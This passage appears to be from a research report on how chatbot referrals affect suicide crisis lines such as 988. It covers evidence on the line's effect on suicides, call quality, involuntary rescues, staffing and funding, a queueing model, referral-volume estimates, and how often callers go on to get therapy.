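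States that promoted 988 probably differed in other ways too. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that states with higher uptake may also have been investing more in suicide prevention generally (*Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*).

Suicides also fell by 4.5% among older people, whom Patel and colleagues treated as a comparison group because they use the Lifeline less. This suggests that something besides the Lifeline also lowered suicides. If it affected young people equally, about 6.5 percentage points of the fall in their suicides would remain, or some 2,600 deaths.

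The line also may not have reached enough people. *988 Contacted More Than 16 Million Times*, a news summary of research by Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), reports that an estimated 2.4% of people had used 988 by the end of 2024. To cut suicides by 11% through its conversations alone, the line would have to serve people at about five times everyone else's risk and save every one of them who would have died. If it saved half of them, they would have to be at more than eleven times the risk. Young people's higher use lowers the risk required, but many callers would have rung the old number anyway, which raises it. Callers to a suicide line could be at that much risk, but that is a strong assumption.

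Alongside the launch of the number, the government put over $1.5 billion into crisis centres and their staff. *Is access to crisis teams associated with changes in behavioral health mortality?* describes how the law also prompted state and federal efforts to expand mobile crisis teams, which visit people where they are, and crisis stabilisation centres, where people can stay for a short time.

It isn't clear how much this wider care had grown by 2024. Thompson (2025) cites a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that found declines in walk-in psychiatric services, mobile crisis units and suicide prevention programmes after the launch. But KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) cites a survey of state agencies in which the number of people using mobile crisis teams rose by 40% from 2022 and the number using stabilisation centres more than doubled. Both could be true if fewer providers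 were each seeing more people. If so, better in-person care may account for some of the prevented deaths that the study links to 988.

*The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against the causal claim. Before 988, some states answered far fewer of their own calls than others. Those states had the most to gain from the new funding, and they went on to answer many more calls. If that saved lives, their suicides should have fallen relative to other states'. Hansen and colleagues found no detectable fall, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest one in the short run.

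The two studies can be reconciled. National backup centres take the calls that a state doesn't answer, so some of the new local capacity went to calls that would have been answered anyway. The new number and its publicity also reached every state at once, so a comparison between states can't detect a benefit they all shared. Patel and colleagues' result could include such a benefit, but it could equally include the effect of any other nationwide change that helped young people after 2022. Patel and colleagues say that their design can't establish cause.

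The 988 line probably prevented some deaths, but probably not all 4,372. Contacts have kept growing and were 15% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. Yet according to KFF, suicides across all ages fell only modestly in 2024 and stayed roughly level in 2025. If the extra contacts saved lives at anything like the rate the 4,372 figure implies, suicides would probably have fallen further.

### When calls go badly

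In the most worrying study of call quality, now over twenty years old, Mishara and colleagues listened to 1,431 calls to an American network of crisis lines in 2003 and 2004. In half of the calls, the counsellor never asked about suicidal thoughts. In 15.6%, the counsellor fell short of minimum standards, for example by showing no empathy or respect. Four counsellors told callers to go ahead and kill themselves. Twice, the researchers had to send help because the counsellor hadn't.

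Standards have probably improved since then. When Ramchand and colleagues monitored 241 calls to ten Californian crisis lines in 2014, counsellors at centres in the national Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. But quality still varied between centres, with callers' distress falling in 28% of calls at the worst and 64% at the best.

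Experience seems to account for some of the variation. In the Quebec study, suicidal urgency rose in 5.4% of calls taken by counsellors with more than 140 hours on the phones and in 12.2% of calls taken by less experienced counsellors. Staff shortages may therefore affect the quality of calls as well as waiting times.

### Unwanted rescue

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) reports a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, in which 41% were concerned that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the non-profit that runs the 988 Lifeline.

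The best figures on how often crisis lines send emergency services without the caller's consent are Drapeau's, from centres that reported 1,968,317 calls between late 2019 and 2023. Counsellors sent emergency services in 38,759 of those calls, or 2.0%. In 16,402 calls, about one in 120, the caller hadn't agreed. In roughly 5,600 more, responders couldn't find the caller, and there is no record of whether the caller had consented. If none of those callers had, the rate would be about one in 90.

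The chance of an involuntary rescue is far higher for people in the most danger. Counsellors classed 66,209 of these calls as involving an imminent risk of suicide, and the number of involuntary rescues equalled 24.8% of that number. The centres counted the two separately, so they may not overlap completely. KokoBot's figure of less than 1% is close to the truth for callers as a whole but could badly mislead someone who is about to attempt suicide. To reassure a user honestly, a chatbot would have to explain that the chance depends on what they tell the counsellor.

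Leigh and colleagues think Vibrant's figure of 2% is a significant underestimate. They cite a 2022 survey in which crisis lines sent the police in an average of 3.6% of calls across 21 states, and in 17.3% of calls in the state with the highest rate. However, the survey included lines outside the Lifeline network, and a few states with high rates raised the average above the median of 2.0%. The evidence better supports their claim that the rate depends on who answers. In 2007, when four Lifeline centres shared their records, one had sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%.

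Drapeau acknowledges that centres chose whether to report and defined imminent risk differently, and that most of the data predate 988. The numbers also don't show whether police or paramedics came, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* points out. If the same rate applied to the 15.8 million calls that KFF counts between 988's launch and early 2026, there would have been up to about 130,000 involuntary rescues.

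Counsellors are more likely to send help when someone has a plan, has attempted suicide before or has already begun to harm themselves, or when a worried friend or relative calls. In 2021, involuntary rescues were more common than voluntary ones in imminent-risk calls from these third parties (28.3% to 16%), perhaps because the counsellor couldn't talk directly to the person at risk. In a study of 491 imminent-risk calls by Gould and colleagues, volunteers had about twice the odds of sending help without consent as paid staff, and counsellors who worked more shifts did so less often. The Lifeline hasn't published figures by race, so outsiders can't check whether Black callers, for example, face unwanted rescue more often.

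Leigh and colleagues collected 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through mental health crises. Those who had experienced a rescue described police violence, forced medication and involuntary hospital stays. Some later lost jobs, went into debt or had stronger suicidal thoughts. Trans Lifeline, whose phone line doesn't call emergency services without consent, helped fund the research, and people with bad experiences had more reason to take part. The report therefore shows what can follow a rescue but not how often it does. In *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care*, people whom police or ambulance crews had taken to hospital gave more mixed accounts. The police ranged from violent to kind, and most of the ambulance crews treated people well.

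The threat of rescue also affects calls that don't end in a rescue. One person Leigh and colleagues interviewed begins every call by denying being in danger, even when actively suicidal, so that the counsellor won't send the police. The same person also tries to sound distressed enough that the counsellor won't hang up. A counsellor can't make a useful safety plan with a caller who is hiding how bad things are, so a policy of sending rescuers could reduce the help that some of the people it is meant to protect receive.

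Crisis lines defend involuntary rescue as a last resort. The Lifeline's policy allows it only when an attempt is under way, or when someone at imminent risk can't or won't do anything to stay safe after the counsellor has tried less invasive options. Drapeau told CBS News that if someone has injured themselves during a call, "you need to respond to that".

The Lifeline also wrote its rules on imminent risk in response to a study that found the opposite failure, counsellors not sending help to callers in danger. Mishara and colleagues monitored calls in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went out to only six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not attempt a rescue.

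Both sides agree that counsellors can't reliably tell who is about to die. Leigh and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of research in which experts' predictions of suicide were about as accurate as chance. Drapeau quotes a psychiatrist who called predictions of imminent suicide "illusory", because risk can change from minute to minute. This is a strong argument against sending the police to someone who has a plan but hasn't acted on it. It is a weak one when an attempt is under way, since the counsellor doesn't need to predict anything. Nobody has published a comparison of outcomes for similar callers with and without an involuntary rescue, so in the cases between these two, neither side can show that its policy saves more lives.

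### Whether chatbot users are like callers

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who decided for themselves to contact a crisis line, rather than people who chose to talk to a chatbot and were then referred to one. Some of the people a chatbot refers have never thought of calling. Ueda-Ballmer surveyed adults under 50 about where they would look for support, and far more named generative AI than 988. Others have considered calling and don't want to, like the reluctant users in the Koko trial.

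People referred by a chatbot might benefit less than the callers in these studies. Someone who calls only because a chatbot kept suggesting it may hang up early or say little, and someone referred because of a false alarm may have nothing to discuss. But they might also benefit more, because a person who has told only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts has never discussed them with a human, whereas many regular callers have done so several times.

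The closest evidence comes from services that contact people first. On the Chinese social network Weibo, Liu and colleagues used machine learning to find comments that suggested suicidal thoughts, then messaged the writers to offer support from a counsellor. Of those who filled in a questionnaire, 90% reported suicidal thoughts and 52% had never sought help. After talking to a counsellor, people used fewer words about death and more about the future. In Israel, volunteers replied to suicidal posts on a question-and-answer site. About 70% of the 116 responses they received were positive and 10% were negative. Neither result includes people who ignored the message, and a change in vocabulary is a weak measure of safety. Still, the results suggest that counsellors can help some people who weren't looking for a crisis line.

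Crisis lines could test this without a trial. The American chat service has already surveyed people about how they felt before and after a chat. If it also asked whether a chatbot had sent them, researchers could check whether those visitors started out as distressed as the others and improved as much.

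## How many more contacts crisis lines can take

The 988 Lifeline answers about twice as many calls as it did when 988 launched in 2022, and callers still wait well under a minute on average. It could probably take many more people referred by chatbots if their numbers grew gradually and funding for more counsellors grew too. A sudden rise would be much harder to handle, especially if people texted, because a text conversation lasts nearly four times as long as a call.

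### What the 988 Lifeline handles now

The best data come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026) covers the 19.1 million contacts that 988 routed to crisis centres between July 2022 and September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in July 2022 | 245,905 | 33,279 | 75,441 |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
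| Answer rate | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
| Average wait, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Average conversation, September 2025 | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

Demand has kept growing since then. KFF counted more than 600,000 contacts a month in the year to March 2026, and often around 700,000 from late 2025 on.

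Counsellors answered roughly 204,000 calls in July 2022 and 414,000 in September 2025, which is good evidence that a crisis line can expand. The answer rate also improved, but incoming calls grew so much that the number left unanswered still rose slightly, from about 42,000 to 46,000 a month.

Texts put more pressure on staff than their numbers suggest. If counsellors had answered every contact in September 2025, the texts would have taken about 106,000 hours of conversation and the calls about 107,000, although there were almost four times as many calls. (Some counsellors handle several texts at once, so the staff time is lower than this.)

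The answer rate covers only contacts that 988 has routed to a centre, so it leaves out people who hang up during the recorded menu or abandon the short survey before a chat. When 988 shortened that survey, more people reached the queue. The rate also counts as unanswered some people who changed their minds or lost their connection. The average wait includes only people who got an answer.

### Local centres and their backup

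In September 2025, local centres answered between 57% and 100% of calls, depending on the state, with a median of 88%. They answered a smaller share of texts, with a median of 60% and a low of about 6%. Twelve states and territories had no local text service.

People not included in these figures may still have reached a counsellor. If a local centre hasn't answered a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within five, 988 sends it to a national backup centre. Counsellors there can help with the immediate crisis but know less about services near the person. Texts may also go to a centre far from the sender, because 988 still routes them by area code. A student who moves across the country and keeps their old number reaches a centre in their home state. The large phone companies have until April 2027 to start sending 988 the approximate location of people who text it.

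National backup receives only a minority of the calls that local centres miss. According to 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report April 2026* (2026), centres in Texas answered 75% of their 27,633 calls that month. Another 7% went to national backup, and callers hung up first on the remaining 18%. Across all states and territories, local centres missed about 56,000 calls, and about 15,000 of those went to backup.

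Spanish speakers have no such backup, because the national centres work only in English. In July 2025, the centre with the most staff for Spanish texts and chats stopped answering them, and another cut its hours to nights only. The answer rate for Spanish chats fell from about 99% when the service began in 2023 to 76% in September 2025. A service this small can lose much of its capacity when one centre withdraws, and a chatbot referring a Spanish speaker to 988 could not detect that loss.

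### Staff

Most centres report that they don't have enough counsellors. *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues, 2026) surveyed leaders at 159 of the network's 206 centres between May and July 2025. Of those who answered the question about ideal staffing, 71% said their centre was understaffed. (KFF's figure of about three in four seems to come from the same survey.) Leaders also reported difficulty finding the money to hire people (89%), recruiting (81%) and keeping staff (79%).

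Leaders have an incentive to report shortages because they depend on public funding. Also, although 87% reported some difficulty staffing for their volume of contacts, only 9% called it very difficult. This is consistent with a network that is stretched but still answers nine calls in ten.

The typical centre is small. Centres averaged nine counsellors on a shift, but a few very large ones raise that average. Most centres also answer other phone lines, such as those that help people find food or housing, and at these centres 988 supplied an average of 45% of contacts. A surge on any line, including 988, could therefore delay people calling the others.

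State officials told GAO that counsellors leave because the work is distressing, the hours run through the night and other jobs pay better. There is no national turnover rate for 988's independent centres. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that 18% of responders at the government-run Veterans Crisis Line left in fiscal 2025 and 17% the year before. If 988's centres lose people at a similar rate, a centre with 20 counsellors has to hire three or four a year to stay the same size. One state told GAO that its recruitment and training process was lengthy, so a centre can't add counsellors within days when contacts suddenly rise.

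The staff shortage extends beyond phone lines. In NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis Workforce Shortages, 2023 and 2026* (2026), states reported worse shortages across their crisis services than three years earlier. Mobile crisis teams, one of the services 988 counsellors try to connect people to, were short of staff in more states than any other setting.

### Money

Federal funding for 988 totals $535 million in fiscal 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Trump administration to restore LGBTQ+ support line*). States are supposed to take over much of the cost of local centres. Twelve have created a monthly phone fee for 988, like the one that pays for 911. These fees range from 12 to 72 cents, and five more states fund 988 through recurring appropriations (The Washington Times, 2026).

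States without dedicated funding rely more on grants that can end. The main federal grant for building up local centres, worth $354.7 million, was due to end on 29 September 2026, though the government planned to offer new agreements. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal money they would shorten their centre's hours and phase out texts and chats. Losing texts and chats would most affect people who prefer typing, as many chatbot users probably do.

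Adam Hoffer of the Tax Foundation doesn't think the problem is a lack of revenue. He told The Washington Times that phone users paid $4 billion in 911 and 988 fees in 2024, but that total combines the two services, so it doesn't show that 988 had enough. Matthews and colleagues didn't find that centres in states with a fee had less trouble paying for staff. This seems to support Hoffer's view better, but only 25 of the centres were in such states, too few to rule out a large benefit from the fee.

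### The LGBTQ+ youth service

From September 2022, young LGBTQ+ people who contacted 988 could choose counsellors trained to support them. Use grew from 1,752 contacts in the first month to 69,571 in June 2025, and by then the service had trouble keeping up. Over the service's life, its monthly answer rate ranged from 62% to 85% for calls and fell as low as 33% for chats, though 988 rerouted contacts that waited too long.

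The government closed 988's LGBTQ+ youth service on 17 July 2025. The federal agency that oversees 988 said the money had run out. Critics blamed the Trump administration, and Congress set aside $33.1 million to bring the service back, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026). It resumed on 30 September 2026, according to Witting's *Lines for Life Welcomes the Return of LGBTQIA+ 988 Option 3* (2026), an announcement for an Oregon crisis line operator. The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) reports that it returned without The Trevor Project, the charity that had helped launch it. By early December, KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) described a quick recovery in its use.

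During the closure, these young people could still contact 988, but they joined the general queue. The Texas Tribune reported that local centres in Texas were already overburdened before they had to take on people who would have used the specialised service. It isn't known how many stopped calling.

The closure also matters to chatbot developers, because a model that had learned to tell a gay teenager to call 988 and press 3 would have given wrong instructions for 14 months, until the option returned. Developers can avoid this by having the chatbot look up services in an up-to-date directory. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes an arrangement of this kind, in which the company ThroughLine helps ChatGPT show users local helplines.

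### Why waits can grow suddenly

A crisis line can seem to be coping well until a fairly small increase in contacts causes long waits. The standard way to calculate these waits is the Erlang C formula.

The formula needs three numbers: the contacts that arrive per hour (λ), the average length of a conversation in hours (T) and the number of counsellors (N). Multiplying the first two gives the load, a = λT, which is the average number of counsellors that the contacts would keep busy. The chance that someone has to wait is then:

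C = [(a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a)] ÷ [(sum of a^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to N − 1) + (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a)]

The mean wait, including people who don't wait at all, is:

W = C × T ÷ (N − a)

The formula divides by N − a, the spare capacity, so the wait becomes extremely long as the load (a) approaches the number of counsellors (N).

Suppose a centre has 18 counsellors and gets 60 contacts an hour, each lasting 15 minutes. On average, 15 counsellors are busy and three are free. The table shows what happens when contacts rise.

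| Contacts per hour | Counsellors | Load | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 15 | 36% | 1.8 minutes |
| 66 (10% more) | 18 | 16.5 | 63% | 6.3 minutes |
| 66 (10% more) | 20 | 16.5 | 32% | 1.4 minutes |
| 72 (20% more) | 18 | 18 | Everyone, eventually | Grows without limit |
| 72 (20% more) | 21 | 18 | 40% | 2.0 minutes |

With 10% more contacts, the wait more than triples. With 20% more, the counsellors have no spare time, and the queue grows until people give up. Two or three extra counsellors would bring the wait back to about where it started, so a centre can handle a modest increase at little expense if it knows the increase is coming. Without that warning, the increase is very disruptive.

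Small centres have longer waits. If the same 18 counsellors worked in three separate centres of six, each with 20 contacts an hour, the mean wait would be 8.8 minutes instead of 1.8, because one centre would often have a queue while another had idle counsellors. National backup partly solves this by letting centres share spare capacity, but only after the caller has waited two minutes.

The formula assumes that contacts arrive at random and at a steady average rate, but crisis lines have busy and quiet hours. It also assumes that nobody hangs up. In practice, the queue on an overloaded line stops growing once enough people have left. With 24% more contacts, this centre would get about 74 an hour and could answer at most 72. It could still report an answer rate as high as 97%, but only if its counsellors never took a break and most callers put up with a long wait. This is a reason to look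 at waits and abandoned contacts together, since either can look acceptable while the other gets worse.

### Two surges

988 experienced something like this in June and July 2024, when texts and chats rose sharply. Officials told GAO that the main causes were outside advertising campaigns and improvements that made the text and chat services easier to use. Waits lengthened and answer rates fell. The longest monthly average waits in GAO's data, over 12 minutes for texts and over 4 for chats, appear to be from that summer. At the national backup centres, which handled most texts at the time, the average wait for texts peaked at more than 21 minutes.

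Calls hardly changed by comparison, and their monthly average wait never went above 39 seconds. This is partly because more centres take calls around the clock and shorter conversations free counsellors sooner.

Chatbot referrals resemble an advertising campaign, so the summer of 2024 is a useful precedent. More people heard about the line and found it easier to use, which is desirable, but for some weeks this made the service worse for people who texted. The service then recovered, which suggests that the network can catch up with a rise in demand if it has time.

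A celebrity's death can cause a much sharper rise. The day after the actor Robin Williams died by suicide in August 2014, calls to the old Lifeline number more than doubled, and counsellors answered a smaller share than usual. Such a surge fades within days or weeks, before a centre can hire anyone. Demand from chatbots would last, so centres could eventually hire for it. But an update to a popular chatbot can change overnight what hundreds of millions of people see, and nobody seems to require developers to warn crisis lines beforehand.

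### A stress test for chatbot referrals

The following calculation illustrates the scale of how many people chatbots might send to crisis lines, but it is not a forecast. It starts from the estimate that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

1. Assume that a fifth of them are in the United States, which gives 240,000 people.
2. Assume that each gets a referral and 16.1% try a crisis service, the lower estimate from the control group in the Koko trial. That gives about 39,000 contacts a week.
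3. Compare this with the roughly 160,000 contacts a week that 988 already receives. The increase is 24%.

Both assumptions could be badly wrong, so the next table varies them. An uptake of 1% is close to the rate for search adverts, and 39.8% is the higher estimate from Koko's control group.

| Uptake | 10% of users are American | 20% are American | 30% are American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 (0.8%) | 2,400 (1.5%) | 3,600 (2.3%) |
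| 5% | 6,000 (3.8%) | 12,000 (7.5%) | 18,000 (11%) |
| 16.1% | 19,000 (12%) | 39,000 (24%) | 58,000 (36%) |
| 39.8% | 48,000 (30%) | 96,000 (60%) | 143,000 (90%) |

The results run from a rounding error to nearly double the current volume, depending mostly on uptake.

The middle case, a 24% increase in contacts, is large, but it amounts to about one extra year of growth. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports that contacts to 988 grew by 23% in fiscal 2025, and that groups representing users described the service as consistent. The network could probably manage the increase over a year if it had more money. If federal funding per contact stayed the same, 24% more contacts would cost the government about $130 million a year. If the increase came in a single week, it would be more than enough to overwhelm the 18-person centre in the example above.

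The effect on staff also depends on how people get in touch. If all 39,000 called, they would add about 15% to the time counsellors spend in conversation, compared with about 57% if they all texted. The texting figure may be more accurate for chatbot users, who are used to typing.

The 24% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, mainly because the same people recur from week to week. Someone who is suicidal for a month may appear in four of OpenAI's weekly counts but call 988 only once. If that were typical, the increase would be about 6%. Koko's 16.1% also covers any crisis service. If we count only the 7.7% who named a text line or hotline, the increase would be 12%.

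Chatbots also don't refer every user. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to resources. This matters less here because the calculation covers only people who show explicit signs, and chatbots rarely fail to refer them.

Other factors could make the number of contacts higher than calculated. The calculation covers only one company's chatbot, and it leaves out people with milder suicidal thoughts and people the chatbot flags by mistake. People may also call more than once. Officials in one state told GAO that a few people each call hundreds of times a week.

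The 39,000 would also not be new contacts, because ChatGPT already gives these users referrals, and anyone who acts on one is already counted in the 160,000. If the middle case were right, about a quarter of 988's contacts would already come from ChatGPT. When GAO asked officials why demand had grown, they mentioned advertising, easier access, natural disasters and high-profile suicides, among other things, but apparently not chatbots. Officials would probably have noticed a source that large, which suggests that actual uptake is well below 16%. This isn't proof, because counsellors may not ask people how they found the number, and GAO interviewed the state officials in the summer of 2025.

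Contacts rose by 15%, or about 21,000 a week, in the year to March 2026. This is a rough upper limit on the increase in contacts from all chatbots over that year, unless demand from other sources fell. Demand from one source may have fallen, since the LGBTQ+ service closed during that year.

If developers got better at persuading people to call, they could reach a very large group. In 2024, an estimated 14.3 million American adults and 2.6 million adolescents had serious thoughts of suicide. The network's volume stays at its present level because most people in crisis don't contact it.

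### Whether chatbots have already changed demand

Staff at some helplines report that chatbots are sending them callers. South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reports that callers to Tele-MANAS, India's national mental health line, increasingly talk to a chatbot first, and that the chatbot sometimes tells them to ring. In Britain, the head of the National Association for People Abused in Childhood said some callers had named ChatGPT as what directed them to seek help. These callers had been using it for "therapy and exploration", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse*, which summarises a report in The Guardian.

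These accounts show that some people do act on a chatbot's suggestion, which the small survey by Ajmani and colleagues couldn't show. But the accounts don't show how many, and neither helpline appears to have published a count. Even a small increase in calls might strain a specialist service. The British charity recorded 36,700 calls over nine years, or about 80 a week, so even ten extra callers a week would be noticeable.

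Chatbots could also reduce demand for crisis lines, because some people may talk to a chatbot instead of contacting one. Samaritans' *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) points out that people can use a chatbot instantly, without the stigma, cost or language barriers that keep them from other help. Contacts to 988 have kept rising while chatbot use has grown, so any reduction hasn't been large enough to stop contacts from rising, but they might have risen faster without chatbots.

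Both effects could be happening at once and partly cancelling out, so neither would be visible in the total. Outages offer one way to separate them. When a major chatbot goes down for a few hours, its users lose both the conversation and the referrals. If contacts to crisis lines rise during outages, chatbots are probably absorbing more demand than they create, and if contacts fall, the opposite is more likely. Crisis lines already record contacts by the hour, so this would be easy to check, although a short outage might affect too few people to cause a measurable change.

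### Crisis lines outside the United States

The same chatbot refers people to services of very different sizes. Britain's best-known line, Samaritans, relies on volunteers and has long said that it responds to a call for help every ten seconds. That is about 60,000 a week. If British people use ChatGPT as much per head as Americans do in the middle case, and 16.1% of those at risk make contact, Samaritans would receive about 7,700 extra contacts a week, or 13% more.

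Lifeline Australia, which also depends heavily on volunteers, takes about a million calls a year. Under the same assumptions, it would get roughly 16% more. Both increases are smaller than the American one because people in these countries already use their lines more per head than Americans use 988. However, when demand rises, a line that depends on volunteers has to find more people willing to volunteer, including overnight, and can't just pay for more hours.

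India has far less capacity for its size than the United States. Tele-MANAS has taken over 3.4 million calls since 2022, while 988 took 15.8 million between July 2022 and March 2026 from a population about a quarter as large. Per head, Indians make roughly a twentieth as many calls. India has other helplines, so this understates the help available, but the gap is too big for them to close easily.

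If a tenth of the 1.2 million users were in India and 16.1% of them contacted Tele-MANAS, the line would receive about 19,000 more calls a week. That would roughly double its volume, which has averaged between 15,000 and 20,000 calls a week since it opened. The real increase would probably be smaller, for the same reasons as in the United States, but even a quarter of it would seriously strain a service that started from so little.

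Some countries have no national crisis line. A chatbot there can suggest emergency services, a doctor or someone the user trusts, but it can't correctly follow a rule to always give a crisis number.

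## Referral to therapists, doctors and lawyers

A crisis call usually lasts minutes, so a counsellor who wants the caller to get treatment also has to refer them to someone else. How callers respond to that second referral is the closest available guide to what happens when a chatbot recommends a therapist.

### From a crisis call to treatment

Linkage to care means whether a person referred onward attends treatment. The two best-known figures for it, 35% and 44%, describe suicidal callers to American crisis lines but don't measure the share who attended treatment.

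The 35% comes from the study of 1,085 suicidal callers in 2003 and 2004 whose suicidal feelings eased during the call. According to *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), researchers interviewed only 380 of them again within three weeks. *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) reports that counsellors had referred 151 of the 380 to a new mental health service. Of those 151, 34 (22.5%) had been to an appointment and another 19 (12.6%) had only booked one, which together make up the 35%. The callers interviewed again had been at lower risk of suicide than those who weren't, so the people in most danger are under-represented.

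The 44% comes from *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, 2012), a study based on interviews with 376 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls in 2006 and 2007. All had received a referral, and 165 had followed one up, but some of those referrals were to another phone line, a social service or clergy. The review by Spahn and colleagues wrongly gives 44% as the share who used mental health care. Only 235 of the callers had a mental health referral, and the results for them vary greatly.

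| Suicidal callers | Number | Used a service within about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to a new mental health provider | 154 | 14.3% went to that provider |
| Referred back to a current or earlier provider | 91 | 68.1% went to that provider |
| Any mental health referral | 235 | 35.7% followed it, 51.9% counting comparable services |
| Already in treatment when they called | 122 | 77.9% used some mental health service |
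| Not in treatment when they called | 112 | 24.1% used some mental health service |

The rows with 14.3% and 24.1% are the relevant ones for a chatbot user who has no therapist. The high rates are for people who already had a clinician, and many of them would presumably have kept their next appointment anyway. Still, the gap is a good reason for a chatbot to ask whether the user has seen anyone before, because going back to a familiar clinician is much easier than finding a new one.

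Two weeks is a short time to find care. Gould and colleagues mention an earlier study of students referred after suicide screening at school. After two years, 70% had followed through, but only a quarter of those who eventually sought treatment did so within a month. The crisis line figures therefore probably understate how many callers eventually got care. But they may also make the service look better than it is, since only about half of the eligible callers took part, and Hoffberg and colleagues judged the crisis line study to have a high risk of bias.

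### Why callers didn't go

Of the 113 suicidal callers who hadn't used a mental health service, 22 didn't remember getting a referral, and six were waiting for someone to call them back. Gould and colleagues asked the other 85 what had stopped them:

- 50.6% thought the problem would pass or that they could handle it themselves
- 41.2% couldn't afford it or lacked adequate insurance
- 31.8% distrusted mental health services, had had a bad experience with them or feared stigma
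- 29.4% had personal reasons, such as being too busy or losing the number
- 23.5% met practical obstacles, such as waiting lists or transport

The Koko trial's menu omitted the most common answer because a bot couldn't tell whether the person giving it was wrong. A chatbot that has talked to someone for weeks might be better able to tell, though nobody has shown that it is.

Waiting lists may still be important despite coming last in this list. People only find out how long the wait is after they decide to seek treatment and work out how to pay, and half of these callers hadn't got that far.

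The 22 people who forgot are a fifth of those who didn't get care. Someone in a crisis may not take in a name and a phone number. A chatbot has an advantage over a phone call here because the referral stays on the screen. The chatbot could also raise the subject again the next day.

### What newer studies add

It isn't clear that the referral itself helps much. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called in 2020 and 2021. About half remembered getting a mental health referral. Those who did were about as likely as the others to have had suicidal thoughts since the call (odds ratio 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.35), and no more likely to say the call had helped. How the counsellor treated them during the call was much more strongly associated with these outcomes.

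This is weak evidence against referring people. Counsellors may have given more referrals to callers who were worse off, which would hide a benefit. Similarly, callers already in treatment were more likely to have suicidal thoughts afterwards (50.3% compared with 32.6%), probably because sicker people are more likely to be in treatment. The interviews also took place 13 days after the call on average, before most people could have had more than one or two sessions.

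Following up with people seems to get more of them into care. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* covered 102,709 people who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line. The letters were associated with more use of outpatient and inpatient mental health care, and it made no difference whether a clinician or a peer signed them. They weren't associated with any change in suicide attempts, so greater use of care doesn't prove that attempts fell.

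The highest linkage rate comes from a service that can arrange care itself. *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff* looked at 60 veterans who had contacted a national hotline about homelessness. Within two weeks, 88.3% had a consult in their medical record, meaning someone in the veterans' health system had at least opened a request for them. Among the 30 whom the best staff had served, the share using outpatient care rose from 60% in the 90 days before contact to 90% in the 90 days after. The sample is small, there was no comparison group of veterans who hadn't contacted the hotline, and a consult doesn't show that the veteran received care. But these veterans didn't have to search for a provider, check their insurance and call around for an opening, as most Americans would.

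### Finding a therapist with a free appointment

The American government's health workforce agency estimated in 2024 that 122 million people, over a third of the population, lived in areas short of mental health professionals. Researchers often measure the effect on patients with secret-shopper studies, in which they call providers and pose as someone who needs an appointment. When Sun and colleagues (2023) did this with psychiatrists in five states, fewer than one in five could take a new patient. The median wait was 67 days for an in-person appointment and 43 days for a video appointment.

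Inaccurate insurance directories make it harder to find a therapist. In 2023, staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called 120 mental health providers listed by private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older people, and got an appointment 18% of the time. That same year, the New York Attorney General's office tried nearly 400 listings from 13 health plans and found that 86% of the providers were unreachable, outside the plan's network or not accepting new patients.

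At an 18% success rate, someone who calls five names has a 37% chance of getting no appointment, assuming the calls are independent. Making five calls at those odds is a lot to ask of a severely depressed person. A chatbot that takes names from such a directory will pass on the same errors, and may make them seem more authoritative than the directory did.

People in England can refer themselves to the National Health Service's free talking therapy programme for depression and anxiety. The standard is for 75% of patients to start treatment within six weeks and 95% within 18, and the programme has generally met it. But the standard covers only the wait for the first session, and some people then wait much longer for the second. People with more severe illness need specialist community services, and the National Audit Office estimated that 1.2 million people were waiting for these in mid-2022.

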